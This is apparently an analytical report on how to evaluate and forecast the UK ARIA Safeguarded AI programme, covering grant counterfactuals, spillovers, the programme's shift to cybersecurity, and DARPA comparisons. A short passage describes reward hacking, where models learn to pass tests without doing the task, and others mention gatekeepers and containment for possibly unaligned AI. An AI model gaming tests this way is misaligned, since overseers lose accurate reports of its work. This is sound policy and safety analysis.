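3. The officials do not know where the line will fall when they rank the applicants.

A company in second place therefore wins in some competitions and loses in others, for reasons unrelated to its quality. Economists use the term regression discontinuity design for comparing companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which is similar to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery.

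Howell used data on more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. A first grant of up to $150,000 increased a company's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250 per cent. It also led to about 19 per cent more employees and 15 per cent more revenue. An earlier paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that a grant raised the chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. Of every 100 winners, then, 19 would raise venture capital, but ten would have done so without the grant, so an agency that took credit for all 19 would be claiming about twice what it had achieved.

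The larger second grants, of up to $1 million, had no measurable effect on jobs or revenue. They seemed to double patents, but too few companies applied for Howell to compare those on either side of the funding cutoff, and the simpler method she used tends to overstate the grants' effect. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, she adds that almost 40 per cent of first-round winners never applied for a second grant, and that a disproportionate share of these had venture capital. Companies that win many awards seem to use them in place of private money.

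The size of the effect also varies between schemes. Santoleri et al. applied the same method to a European scheme with grants of up to €2.5 million and found an increase in citation-weighted patents of only 15 to 31 per cent. Howell's figure of 250 per cent is good evidence about small American energy companies, but not a reliable estimate for other companies.

This method cannot measure what Safeguarded AI has achieved, because it requires hundreds of ranked applicants and ARIA planned to fund only three to six teams to build secure software. ARIA could still rank its applicants and keep track of the ones it turned down. If a rejected team builds much the same component by 2028 with someone else's money, ARIA's grants for that kind of work probably saved little time. Tracking them would cost very little and would give the best evidence anyone could get of what would have happened without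 ARIA's funding.

### When other people benefit

Howell's comparison covers only the companies that applied, so it leaves out most spillovers, the benefits and harms that reach people outside the funded projects. It may also understate the effect of a grant, because the gap between winning and losing applicants shrinks if the losers learn from the winners.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied the same department's grants to small companies. They estimate that for every patent a recipient produces, others produce three more. About 60 per cent of these spillovers occur in the United States, and many are in technologies quite different from those the grants were meant to support.

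They had to solve two problems to get this number. One was that one company can learn from another without citing it. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which describes an earlier version of the work, explains that they matched the wording of the department's calls for proposals to the wording of patents. This linked each grant to a narrow class of technology. If company A wins a grant and company B builds on its work, B's patent appears in the same class even if A never patented anything.

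The other problem was that officials may fund technologies that are about to take off anyway. Myers and Lanahan avoided this by using the automatic top-ups that some American states add to federal grants. Two technologies might receive the same federal funding, but one gets more in total because its grant winners happen to be in a generous state. This extra money has little to do with how promising the technology is, so any extra patents that follow are probably due to the money.

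The ratio depends on what counts as a related patent. In the earlier version, the broadest definition gave one patent per $1.05 million when counting only recipients' patents, and one per $298,000 when counting everyone's in the country. That is 3.5 patents in total for each one by a recipient, including 2.5 by other people. Under the strictest definition, which counted only patents close to the grant's purpose, other people produced 0.5 patents for each one by a recipient.

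Some of the spillovers were negative. In the earlier version, inventors in states without a grant winner produced fewer patents in the same technologies, perhaps because they gave up competing. An evaluator who looked only at the winners' neighbours would have overestimated the benefit.

### Does public money replace private money?

A government programme can also change how much companies spend on research. If good engineers are scarce, the programme may hire them away from companies, which economists call crowding out. If the programme pays for laboratories or knowledge that companies can also use, companies may spend more on research, which is called crowding in.

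It is hard to tell which is happening, because governments often fund industries that are already growing. To get around this, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. Some industries always depend on defence money more than others. Suppose aerospace usually gets a tenth of the defence research budget. If that budget goes up by $1 billion after an attack, the predicted increase for aerospace is $100 million, whatever state the industry is in. Moretti and colleagues used such predictions to isolate the changes in public funding that an industry's own prospects had not caused.

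They applied the method to 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, and to French companies. A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 per cent. For American aerospace in 2002, they estimate that $3.0 billion of defence research brought in $1.9 billion of private spending, or about 64 cents for each public dollar.

So crowding in seems to be more common than crowding out, at least in defence. But companies' research spending is a cost, and the benefit is what the research produces. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research between 2001 and 2004 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

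Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent on non-defence research in the United States. According to ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, they find no significant effect of defence research on productivity. This does not really contradict Moretti and colleagues, because an effect as small as theirs would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

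Average returns like these don't measure the value of a particular programme. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites an estimate by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that each dollar of research and development brings $13.30 of benefits to the whole economy. Multiplying ARIA's £59m by 13.3 gives £785m, but any programme with the same budget would get that figure, even if it produced nothing. The average includes the rare, enormous successes, and we can't tell from it whether Safeguarded AI will be one of them.

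Evaluators also have to decide whose benefits count. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, calculate that the United States captures only about half the productivity benefits of its public non-defence research. Britain is much smaller and ARIA is giving its tools away, so most users will probably be abroad. It seems reasonable to report both a British and a world total.

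### What patents and citations miss

Most of these studies count patents, because patents are public and dated. Norm Augustine, who chaired the report that led to ARPA-E, told Physics Today that some organisations file four or five patents where one would do, to impress a funder or a boss. Some large companies avoid patents because filing one reveals what the company is working on.

Counting only patents can even make funding cuts look good for innovation. Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding had fallen. Her NBER summary reports that the cuts nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up and reduced publications, but doubled the chance of being an inventor on a patent. This was partly because companies replaced the government as funders, and companies prefer to own the results.

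This matters for Safeguarded AI because its toolkit is open source. The programme could change how engineers write software without producing any patents. A better measure than patents would be a list of the projects that depend on the toolkit and would have to replace it if it disappeared. Citations are a poor substitute because few programmers cite the software they use. Innovation Growth Lab reports that even among patents, citations would have missed about half of the spillovers that Myers and Lanahan found.

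Trained people are another omission. Strategic Computing trained researchers who went on to work on speech and self-driving vehicles long after DARPA had abandoned the original goals. Helper, Makan and Shoag (2026), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Outcomes*, found that wages rose for residents who stayed in the counties where the US government set up its national laboratories. Children who were at school when a laboratory arrived also ended up with more education. This happened despite the secrecy around nuclear research, which would have kept much of the work out of patents and journals. For Safeguarded AI, an evaluator could find out where team members are working three years later and whether they still use what they learned. The benefit is only what they learned beyond what they would have learned in another job.

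Negative results are the hardest to count, because their benefit is work that other people do not do. Suppose a team publishes a report showing why a promising way of modelling power grids cannot work. If five other groups would each have spent £200,000 finding this out, the report saves £1m, but only if those groups read it and change their plans. An evaluator would have to ask other groups whether they had done so.

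Early surveys can also miss most of a programme's returns. ITIF's *Solving the Surveyor's Dilemma* (2020) estimates that surveys taken three years after small-business research awards ended missed 72.8 per cent of the revenue the projects would eventually earn. Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, so an estimate of its benefits made in 2030 would probably be far too low and would need updating later.

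### Keeping a spillover account

Evaluators could record all this in a spillover account, which lists the benefits and harms of a programme one at a time. Five rules would prevent most of the exaggeration described above:

1. **Name the user.** "The water industry" cannot confirm that it uses a tool, but a particular water company can.
2. **Estimate how much sooner the result came.** Somebody would eventually have invented most useful things.
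3. **Apply the programme's share.** Other funders, companies and unpaid volunteers usually helped.
4. **Count each benefit once.** If a verified server prevents a break-in that would have cost a company £1m, and the company's insurer would have paid, the saving is still £1m and not £2m.
5. **Subtract the harms.** These include the cost of installing the tool and the work that scarce specialists would otherwise have done.

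Suppose a tool is worth £40m a year to its users, after they have paid for installing and running it. The programme and its partners brought it forward by one year, and the programme deserves 25 per cent of the credit. The entry is then:

£40m a year × 1 year × 25% = £10m

Only the first year of benefits counts as extra, even if people use the tool for decades, because they would have had it from the second year onwards without the programme. This still works if the tool catches on slowly. Suppose its value is £10m in the first year, £20m in the second, £30m in the third and £40m a year from then on. Starting a year earlier gains £10m in each of the first four years and nothing afterwards, which again comes to £40m. If something better replaces the tool after two years, the gain is only £20m.

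The second and third rules can overlap. In the example, the programme and its partners together brought the tool forward by a year, and the share divides the credit among them. If the evaluator instead estimates that the tool would have arrived three months later without the programme but with its partners, the entry is £40m × 0.25 = £10m, and no share is applied. Applying a 25 per cent share as well would wrongly reduce it to £2.5m.

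Shares of credit are usually better, because they can be made to add up to the total benefit. Suppose the tool would have come a year later if either ARIA or a university had not taken part. Each could truthfully claim to have made a £40m difference, but the users gained only £40m in total.

The inputs are mostly guesses, so an entry should have a range. If the tool came between six months and two years sooner, and the programme's share is between 10 and 40 per cent, the benefit is between £2m and £32m. That range is very wide, but giving only "£10m" would overstate how precise the estimate is.

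These rules help to check large claims. ARIA's cybersecurity call estimates that "a robust solution to cyber defence" would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It bases this on the total cost of cyberattacks, which it puts at several trillion pounds, and the 30 to 40 per cent of attacks that do not rely on tricks such as phishing. This may be a fair estimate of the size of the problem, but the programme will achieve less, because no single project will stop all such attacks. Suppose one verified component prevents one part in 100,000 of a trillion pounds of losses, or £10m a year. If the programme brings it forward by six months and ARIA deserves half the credit, the benefit to count is £2.5m, or less if attackers switch to phishing.

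### When private companies are doing the same work

An ARIA programme is supposed to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". For AI-assisted verification, this has become much harder to show since 2024. AI companies want models that write correct code, and writing proofs is good training for that. Their spending is a major reason AI can now write proofs as fast as it does.

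In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he saw less value in paying a team to develop machine-learning capabilities for the programme because he expected many of them to arrive soon "by default". ARIA was right to consider this counterfactual before spending the money.

The remaining projects need the same treatment. Suppose a verified SSH server is worth £20m a year and ARIA deserves half the credit. In 2024 an evaluator might have guessed that nobody else would build one for another three years, which would credit ARIA with £30m. If the guess is now six months, because a small company could do the job with a commercial AI model, ARIA's credit falls to £5m, even though the server and its users are the same.

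This does not affect everything in the programme equally. These are rough guesses at how much time ARIA might save:

| Result | Who might produce it without ARIA | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes proofs faster | Several AI companies | 0–3 months |
| Verified SSH server | A security company or open-source developers | 6–12 months |
| Public red-team reports on verified software | A few research groups, since companies often keep such reports private | 1–2 years |
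| A common language for modelling software, physics and uncertainty together | A few university groups | 2–5 years, if anyone uses it |

The last row is the most likely to be additional, but also the least certain to have users. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, suggest that evaluators ask how public grants affect what people invent, as well as who invents it. By that test, the modelling language looks like a better use of public money than another proof-writing tool.

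Private progress can also increase the value of ARIA's work. If AI makes proofs very easy to produce, a good specification becomes more useful because many more people can prove things about it. A library of audited specifications might save less time than it would have in 2024 but be worth far more per year. An evaluator should therefore revise the estimates of both time saved and value per year.

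There are also few experts in formal verification. If ARIA's teams hire specialists who would otherwise have verified software at an AI company, the work the company loses offsets part of the benefit. Moretti and colleagues found little sign of such displacement across whole industries, but it is more likely in a small field over a couple of years, before universities can train more specialists.

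### Training AI on the open toolkit

The hardest spillover to count involves the AI companies. Dalrymple expects them to train their models on the toolkit, and ARIA will release it as open source partly for that reason. He calls this "a win-win", because models that are better at proofs will make the toolkit more valuable.

There is a good case for counting this as a benefit. A handful of companies supply the models that most programmers use, so if those models learn to write verified code, verification could spread much faster than ARIA could spread it by funding teams. Proofs also give better feedback than tests. During training, models sometimes learn to pass the tests without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A proof has to cover every case, so cheating is harder, although a model could still exploit a weak specification.

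The objection is that companies would be using public money to make their models more capable in general. A model that gets better at long chains of exact reasoning may also get better at writing software, doing AI research or finding security holes. ARIA justifies the programme partly by arguing that verification has not kept pace with AI. If the toolkit also speeds up AI, that offsets some of the benefit, and nobody can withdraw an open-source release.

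The companies probably have so much other training material that the toolkit will make hardly any difference to their progress, but this limits the benefit as well as the harm. ARIA can't claim both that its toolkit will bring verified code forward by a year because companies will train on it, and that it won't speed up AI because they would have trained on something similar anyway. To claim the benefit without the harm, ARIA would need evidence that training on the toolkit gives AI skills that are useful for verification and not much else. This is more plausible for modelling power grids than for proving things about ordinary programs.

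Some invented numbers show how sensitive the entry is. Suppose training on the toolkit brings forward verified software worth £400m a year by three months, and ARIA's share is 20 per cent. The benefit is £20m. Suppose it also brings forward general AI capability by one day, with the same share. The harm exceeds the benefit if losing a day of preparation costs the world more than £100m. People who fear an AI catastrophe would put that cost far higher, while people who expect AI to cure diseases would count gaining the capability a day sooner as another benefit.

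No accounting rule can settle that disagreement, so this entry is best listed separately, with a range that includes negative values, and left out of the programme's total. But an experiment could narrow the range. An AI company could train two copies of a small model, one on tasks from the toolkit and the other on the same amount of ordinary programming and mathematics, then test both on verification and on unrelated work. If the first copy is better at verification but no better at the unrelated work, Dalrymple's "win-win" would be much easier to believe.

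## How are the current government programmes doing?

Safeguarded AI has about a year left and has not yet met any of the main goals that Dalrymple set for it in 2024. ARIA has abandoned two of them and replaced two with cybersecurity work, and three are still open. This is not as bad as it sounds, because most of the goals were not due until the end of the programme and ARIA had good reasons for some of the changes.

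### The original goals

The table lists what Dalrymple hoped to achieve and how he meant to show it. The last column is a judgement.

| Goal in 2024 | Test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let experts who are not mathematicians describe their own systems formally | A working tool, with models that connect across fields | Open |
| Give AI a language for writing proofs, and a program to check them | AI systems can submit an output and revise it until it passes | Open |
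| Let the people affected decide which risks are acceptable | Procedures that can approve or block a deployment | Open |
| Train an AI controller that provably meets a safety specification | In simulation, it beats uncertified controllers on performance and resilience | Abandoned |
| Get such a system into use | An organisation keeps one running in production | Replaced |
| Show what the approach is worth | A demonstration that improves on existing operations, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds | Replaced |
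| Win a scientific consensus for using advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees | Agreement that this is feasible within 15 years and keeps more than 5 per cent of AI's potential value | Abandoned |

Dalrymple grouped the work into three technical areas: scaffolding (the tools for models and proofs), machine learning, and applications. Each was meant to refute a sceptical claim. The claim for machine learning was that a provably safe AI could never compete with an ordinary one. He wrote that success in any one area would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show a workable path to safe transformative AI. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning area, so the programme can still succeed in one of the other two areas but can no longer succeed in all three.

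The consensus in the last row was the most ambitious goal. Dalrymple treated the choice facing AI developers as a game, and in a revised version of the plan guessed that people expected AI with safety guarantees to take 30 years of research and earn about 3 per cent of what unrestricted AI would. Developers who believe that have no reason to want an agreement to hold back. If a successful programme persuaded them that the figures were more like 13 years and 6 per cent, they would be in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each does best to hold back as long as the others do.

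These numbers come from a simplified model and may be wrong, but they represent beliefs that a survey could measure. Surveying AI researchers in 2024 and again in 2027 would show whether their estimates had moved in the right direction.

### From theory to cybersecurity

At the launch, ARIA offered the first £3.5m for scaffolding. It chose 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, to define a language in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and proof certificates. The researchers were to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation. ARIA's August 2026 project list marks 15 of the 22 as active and seven as closed. The closed projects may have finished on time, or ARIA may have stopped them.

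The May 2026 plan still promises a reference definition of the language, one of the few outputs that have stayed the same throughout. It should be easy to check in a year whether that document exists. Dalrymple had a more demanding test for the theorists, which was how much they built on each other's work. An outsider could check this from their papers.

Dalrymple relaxed one standard before any of the bigger changes. His first plan asked for proven upper bounds on risk. The revised plan also accepts estimates that are guaranteed only to converge on the correct value, because he was unsure whether AI could produce full proofs for such complicated systems. The subtitle changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design". He rightly explained the new standard at the front of the document, but both texts are numbered 1.1, so a forecaster who refers to "version 1.1"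 could mean either standard.

In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2m for three to six teams of software developers to turn the theory into a usable platform, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Two months later, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would start on applications. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. This is sensible groundwork, but still far from an AI that a drug company trusts to run its deliveries.

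The machine-learning award was the largest single piece of the original plan. ARIA's archived call offered £18m, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation, and ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have trained existing AI models to do four jobs:

1. Turn human knowledge, such as scientific papers and engineering drawings, into formal world models.
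2. Reason consistently about what those models imply.
3. Verify that a proposed action or plan is safe.
4. Train controllers that perform well, each with a safer backup to take over when verification fails.

In late 2025, shortly before the competition's final proposals were due, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, because he now expected AI companies to develop many of these skills anyway. In ARIA's account, the chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive soon agreed. Dalrymple admits that it had not occurred to him that he could stop it.

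Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, which was meant to use AI with safety guarantees in physical systems such as power grids. The existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as programme director. The handover looks orderly, because Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began and ARIA told the teams building the toolkit that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

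In her May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, Ammann moved the £18m to the toolkit and made cybersecurity the first application. She also renumbered the technical areas, so "Technical Area 2", which used to mean machine learning, now means applications. Anyone who reads in 2028 that Technical Area 2 succeeded will need to know that this is not the area ARIA cancelled.

### The eight cybersecurity projects

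ARIA planned to spend £20m on three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. It is now backing eight projects with £22m. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, and include hardware as well as software. ARIA may fund more projects. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as the deadline for another batch of proposals, and ARIA still accepts applications, though it expects to fund only a few this way.

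More projects mean more targets for the red team, whose budget in ARIA's cybersecurity call was £2–3m. If all eight projects build something, that budget allows about £36,000 to £54,000 for each attack, half the earlier figure for four teams. ARIA may have increased the budget, so it would be worth asking.

According to the call's timetable, the first eight-week sprint ended in late October. ARIA does not seem to have published any results from it yet. An interim milestone and workshop should follow the third sprint, around February or March 2027, which would be a natural time to release the first red-team reports. Until then, outsiders can judge the choice of projects but not their progress.

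### Three questions for a change of plan

Three questions help to tell a sensible change of goal from a quiet retreat:

1. Has an assumption that the director stated in advance turned out to be false?
2. Is the new test as hard as the old one?
3. Does the programme record the old goal as unmet?

The third question matters because dropping goals can make a programme look more successful. If a programme starts with six goals, drops three and meets two of the rest, it can report a success rate of 67 per cent, even though it met only 33 per cent of its original goals.

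Here is how ARIA's changes do:

| Change | Assumption shown false? | New test as hard? | Old goal recorded as unmet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting weaker guarantees, 2024 | No | No | The change is explained |
| Cancelling the machine-learning award, 2025 | In part | No comparable test | The award is marked as cancelled, but not the goal |
| Replacing physical applications, 2026 | Yes, but it explains only part of the change | Harder in some ways, easier in others | The area is marked as "repurposed" |
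| Giving up on consensus, 2026 | No, only judged less likely | No | More or less, in one sentence |

#### The machine-learning award

The award depended on the assumption that AI companies would not soon develop the same skills, which was wrong for proofs about software. Eleven months after ARIA announced the cancellation, Anthropic published Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries. It would now be hard to argue that a British non-profit should have spent £18m on teaching AI to prove things about code.

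But proving things about code is only part of one of the four jobs. Anthropic's result does not show that any AI can write a trustworthy model of a power grid, or train a controller that provably keeps the grid stable. In HASH's view, the new plan has "stepped back" from using machine learning to build world models. The company is continuing that work itself because it thinks the question still matters.

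Disappointing proposals are another possible reason for the cancellation, since they too would have made Dalrymple likely to choose nobody. In 2024 he listed three things he was still trying to work out, and one was whether ARIA could attract strong enough machine-learning teams in Britain. The only reason he gives is that the work had become less valuable, and that may well be the whole story. ARIA could settle the matter by publishing a short, anonymous summary of its assessment of the teams it had paid to write proposals.

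Dalrymple says that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months was more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also exceeded expectations. It is similarly hard to check how surprised he was, because he does not say what he had expected. If he had written down even a rough forecast in 2024, anybody could compare it with METR's figures.

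#### Physical applications

ARIA says it made this change because progress in AI has falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI can do both good and harm). The argument seems to be that a gatekeeper reduces danger only if people have to go through it. If anyone can get an equally powerful AI without a gatekeeper, putting one in front of a grid controller doesn't stop an attacker who uses the other AI.

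This argument is reasonable, and the original plan did depend on something like that hypothesis, but the hypothesis was not among the three open questions Dalrymple listed at the start. The argument also doesn't explain why ARIA gave up on the grid, because whether a grid operator would trust and use a verified controller has little to do with which other AI models are publicly available. A successful demonstration would now do less to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but it could still save a lot of money, which was half of the original purpose.

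Dalrymple's own explanation is more convincing. He now expects AI to change society sooner than he once did, so he wants results sooner, and engineers get feedback on software much faster than on physical infrastructure. A company can install a new server in a week, while a grid operator might reasonably want years of trials before letting a neural network control power stations.

It's difficult to say whether the new test is as hard as the old one. It is harder in some respects, because the software has to be good enough for production and professional attackers will try to break it. No such attack was promised for the grid controller. But the teams no longer need to model anything as messy as the weather or the behaviour of electricity customers, verify a neural network, or show that the network performs better than the existing system. And DARPA's HACMS programme had already protected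 a helicopter with verified software, so we would mainly learn about cost and scale from a success.

The 2024 plan lists many possible applications, from drug trials to air traffic control, but not cybersecurity. Yet cybersecurity fits most of Dalrymple's criteria for an application very well: scientists already understand software, people need a high degree of trust in it, its problems come in many sizes, and there are existing systems to compare with.

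#### Consensus

Ammann deserves credit for announcing this change at the start of her plan. But the new goal, making society more resilient, has no numbers to replace the old goal's 15 years and 5 per cent. Almost any useful secure software makes society slightly more resilient, so the new goal is practically impossible to miss.

### Sound management or retreat?

The case for sound management is that ARIA did what an ARPA-style agency is supposed to do. It gave a director a lot of freedom, and when the facts changed, he stopped spending money on something that other people were about to provide. He did this before ARIA had paid out the £18m. The new focus is also urgent, because AI is making attacks on software much easier.

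The argument that the programme has retreated starts with its purpose. In 2024 ARIA wanted to control what a powerful AI does, but now it mostly wants to protect software from people who use powerful AI to attack it. Both are worth doing, but a perfectly secure server doesn't stop an AI from giving bad instructions to a power station it is allowed to control. And if AI is advancing faster than ARIA expected, the original problem has become more urgent, so that seems a weak reason to switch to a different one.

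The new plan also relies more on other people to make AI safe. The gatekeeper was supposed to be useful even if the AI behind it was not aligned at all. Under the new plan, the teams never have to trust an AI's proof, but they will get less useful work out of AI if it is unreliable or poorly aligned. Ammann lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading AI models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

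The end of the machine-learning award also removed a safeguard. Dalrymple thought the skills the award was meant to develop would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. He therefore wanted the winning organisation to work in secret, under strict security, with an independent board to decide whether publishing any of its work would benefit humanity. ARIA now wants AI companies to train on its open-source toolkit, which could teach their models very similar skills. Keeping one non-profit's work secret would probably have protected nobody, but ARIA has not explained why a risk that justified these precautions in 2024 no longer requires any.

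The reason for ending the award may also apply to the cybersecurity projects, which were only a few weeks old when Anthropic published its proofs. ARIA can answer that its teams will try to prove harder properties and will face a red team. That answer holds at least until AI companies start doing both.

Some of the original ambition has survived. At least one of the eight projects is about containing AI agents, though this could mean something much simpler than a gatekeeper. A secure container limits which files and networks an agent can reach, while a gatekeeper has to predict how the agent's actions will affect the world. Among the theory projects still active, one at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents, and another, led from Southampton, works on foundations for verified machine learning. The toolkit is still meant to handle physical processes and neural networks.

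Both readings seem partly right. Cancelling the award was good management, but the programme as a whole has still moved away from its original goal, perhaps wisely. This matters to forecasters because the cybersecurity projects now test a different claim. If all eight succeed, that will be strong evidence that AI makes verified software affordable, but very little evidence that anyone can build a gatekeeper for an advanced AI.

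### What outsiders can check

ARIA has published more than many research agencies do. Its website has the original plan, the new one and the reasons for the changes.

The cybersecurity teams must publish their specifications and proofs, but they own the software they build and can keep it private for at least a year after they finish. An outsider normally needs the program to rerun a proof about it. Someone who has only the specification and the proof can see what a team claims to have proved, but may not be able to confirm that the claim is about the software a customer has installed. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Until something like that is practical, evaluators should ask each team for access to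 the code, or at least ask that a trusted third party check it.

The duty to publish does not cover the red-team reports. ARIA wants these reports to be clear enough to serve as "a credible external record" of how well each system withstood attack, but they can't do that if outsiders never read them. Publishing them a few months late, after the builders have fixed any vulnerabilities, would give outsiders most of the benefit at little risk.

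ARIA's spending is hard to follow. It has announced £3.5m for theory, £14.2m for the platform, £18m for the expanded toolkit and £22m for the cybersecurity projects, which adds up to £57.7m. That leaves £1.3m of the £59m for the nine application teams, the teams that wrote machine-learning proposals, the social scientists, and any further cybersecurity projects, which would cost about £3m each. Probably some of these sums overlap, or ARIA spent less on some calls than it offered. A one-page table of actual awards would clear this up.

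An outsider cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to ask for that table, because Parliament left ARIA out of the Act when it created the agency in 2022. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small organisation. The exemption makes the programme harder to judge. The request that revealed the cost of Strategic Computing would not have worked on ARIA. The Act does cover universities, so outsiders may be able to get some records from places such as the University of York, which leads one of the theory projects. However, universities can refuse to release commercially sensitive material.

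The head of the National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts to check that the figures are right and that the money went on purposes Parliament had approved. The audit does not assess the quality of the research. A value-for-money study by the same office could go further, and a parliamentary committee could question ARIA's chief executive in public. The best time for either would be 2029 or later, when the teams have had a fair chance to find users. Both should start from the 2024 goals as well as the 2026 ones.

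### DARPA's programmes

DARPA has started three programmes on related problems. They are useful comparisons because each overlaps with a different part of what ARIA has tried to do.

PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is the programme closest to ARIA's cybersecurity projects. It aims to let ordinary software engineers, with no training in formal methods, prove that their software is secure and repair the proofs when the code changes. A fair test would be to give such an engineer a verified program, ask for a small change, and measure how long it takes to repair the proof. If the engineer needs a specialist every time, PROVERS has not achieved its aim, even if its researchers complete many proofs themselves.

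Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which followed DARPA's Assured Autonomy, is closer to the machine-learning work that ARIA cancelled. It should be judged by whether the assurance still holds in conditions that were absent from training, where neural networks tend to fail.

Unlike either part of ARIA's programme, DARPA's AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI model can do, so that users know in advance when it will perform well. An outsider could test such a guarantee quite easily. For example, if the theory implies that a model will get at least 95 per cent of a certain kind of task right, the outsider could choose 1,000 new tasks of that kind at random and give them to the model. If the theory is correct and the tasks are independent, the model should get about 950 or more right. Chance alone would rarely take the score below 936, which is two standard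 deviations lower, so a score of 900 would refute the guarantee.

DARPA is easier than ARIA to investigate from outside, because the US Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The Pentagon also publishes a budget request each year that describes DARPA's plans for its programmes. Comparing these plans from year to year is an easy way to find out whether a programme is still receiving money and whether its goals have changed, although a programme that disappears from the budget may have finished or failed.

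## How can the evidence be turned into a forecast?

Outsiders can make a useful forecast for Safeguarded AI before ARIA publishes any results from its cybersecurity projects if they write questions that can be settled later, start from past success rates, and decide in advance how new evidence will change their probabilities. The probabilities here are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own and recalculate.

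### Writing the questions

ARIA wrote in its cybersecurity call that it hopes to show that proofs written with AI can make "high-assurance cyber defence practical at scale". The obvious question to forecast is whether Safeguarded AI will have shown this by the end of 2028.

Suppose that in December 2028 one water company has a verified remote-access gateway on 40 of its machines. Engineers have to select it from a menu, and most still use the old one. A month earlier, an intruder got through the new gateway because somebody had configured it badly.

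A supporter would say that ARIA had succeeded, because a real company runs proven software and the proof still holds. A critic would say that one company is not "scale", that software most engineers avoid is not "practical", and that the intruder got in. Both answers are honest. The critic would also object to a footnote in the call that excludes misconfiguration from the attacks it covers, along with social engineering, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels (such as working out a secret key from a chip's power use).

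The questions below are much less open to dispute. They are the tests suggested earlier for SSH, adapted so that a forecaster can ask them about each of the eight projects.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical result | By 31 March 2028, has an outside engineer rerun the proof on the version delivered by 30 November 2027, and did the final red-team report on that version record no successful attack within the threat model? | The program, specification, proof and red-team report | An engineer with no ARIA funding |
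| Adoption | On 31 December 2028, has a component that passed the first test been running by default at a named operator for at least three months? | Written confirmation from the operator | An independent security researcher |
| Wider use | By 31 December 2030, do five organisations with no ARIA funding run a component that passed the adoption test, or sell products containing it? | Product documents and public software records | The same researcher |
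| Changed requirements | By 31 December 2034, does a regulator or standards body require machine-checked proofs for this type of software? | The text of the rule | A lawyer who works on technical standards |

Some of the terms need definitions:

- The component is the one the team presents at ARIA's final showcase. Each team may build about seven, and otherwise people could argue later about which one counted.
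- "By default" means that the software runs unless somebody turns it off.
- A named operator is an organisation outside the team that the judge can identify and contact. Secret users don't count, although there may be some.
- Only the eight projects that ARIA was funding in October 2026 count. ARIA may add more, so a question about "any funded project" would get easier each time a team joined.
- If ARIA won't show the judge the red-team report, the judge decides on the proof alone and says so.

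It is tempting to use the agency's website to settle the questions, but ARIA's *Funded projects* does not contain enough information.

### From past rates to a chain

Each estimate starts from the closest past rate, then moves up or down for specific differences.

| Step | Past rate | Adjustments, in percentage points | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound technical result | 77% (34 of 44 completed Rapid Innovation projects) | −15 because ARIA's projects also have to survive a red team; +8 because teams can choose new targets every eight weeks | 70% |
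| Adoption, if the result is sound | 32% (Navy products in use, among those whose fate was settled) | −12 because the Navy's products had a likely customer and more time; +10 because software is quicker to install; +5 for ARIA's help with adoption | 35% |
| Wider use, if adopted | 25% (eight top performers among early Advanced Technology Program projects, against 32 with a product on the market) | None | 25% |

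ARIA's help includes introductions to infrastructure operators and possibly extra money for a team whose component is close to deployment.

The sizes of the adjustments are guesses, but writing them down lets two people who disagree about the forecast find out which guess they disagree about. The third rate is the weakest because the Advanced Technology Program's ratings covered the knowledge a project created as well as how many people used its product.

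The three steps form a chain. A component can pass the adoption test only if it has passed the technical one, and the wider-use test only if it has passed both, so the probabilities multiply:

- Sound technical result: 70%
- Adoption: 0.70 × 0.35 = about 25%
- Wider use: 0.70 × 0.35 × 0.25 = about 6%

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Of the 34 Rapid Innovation projects that demonstrated their technology, 22 (65 per cent) transitioned. Using that rate for the second step would raise the chance of adoption from 25 to 46 per cent. The Navy's rate is a better match because it counts products in use.

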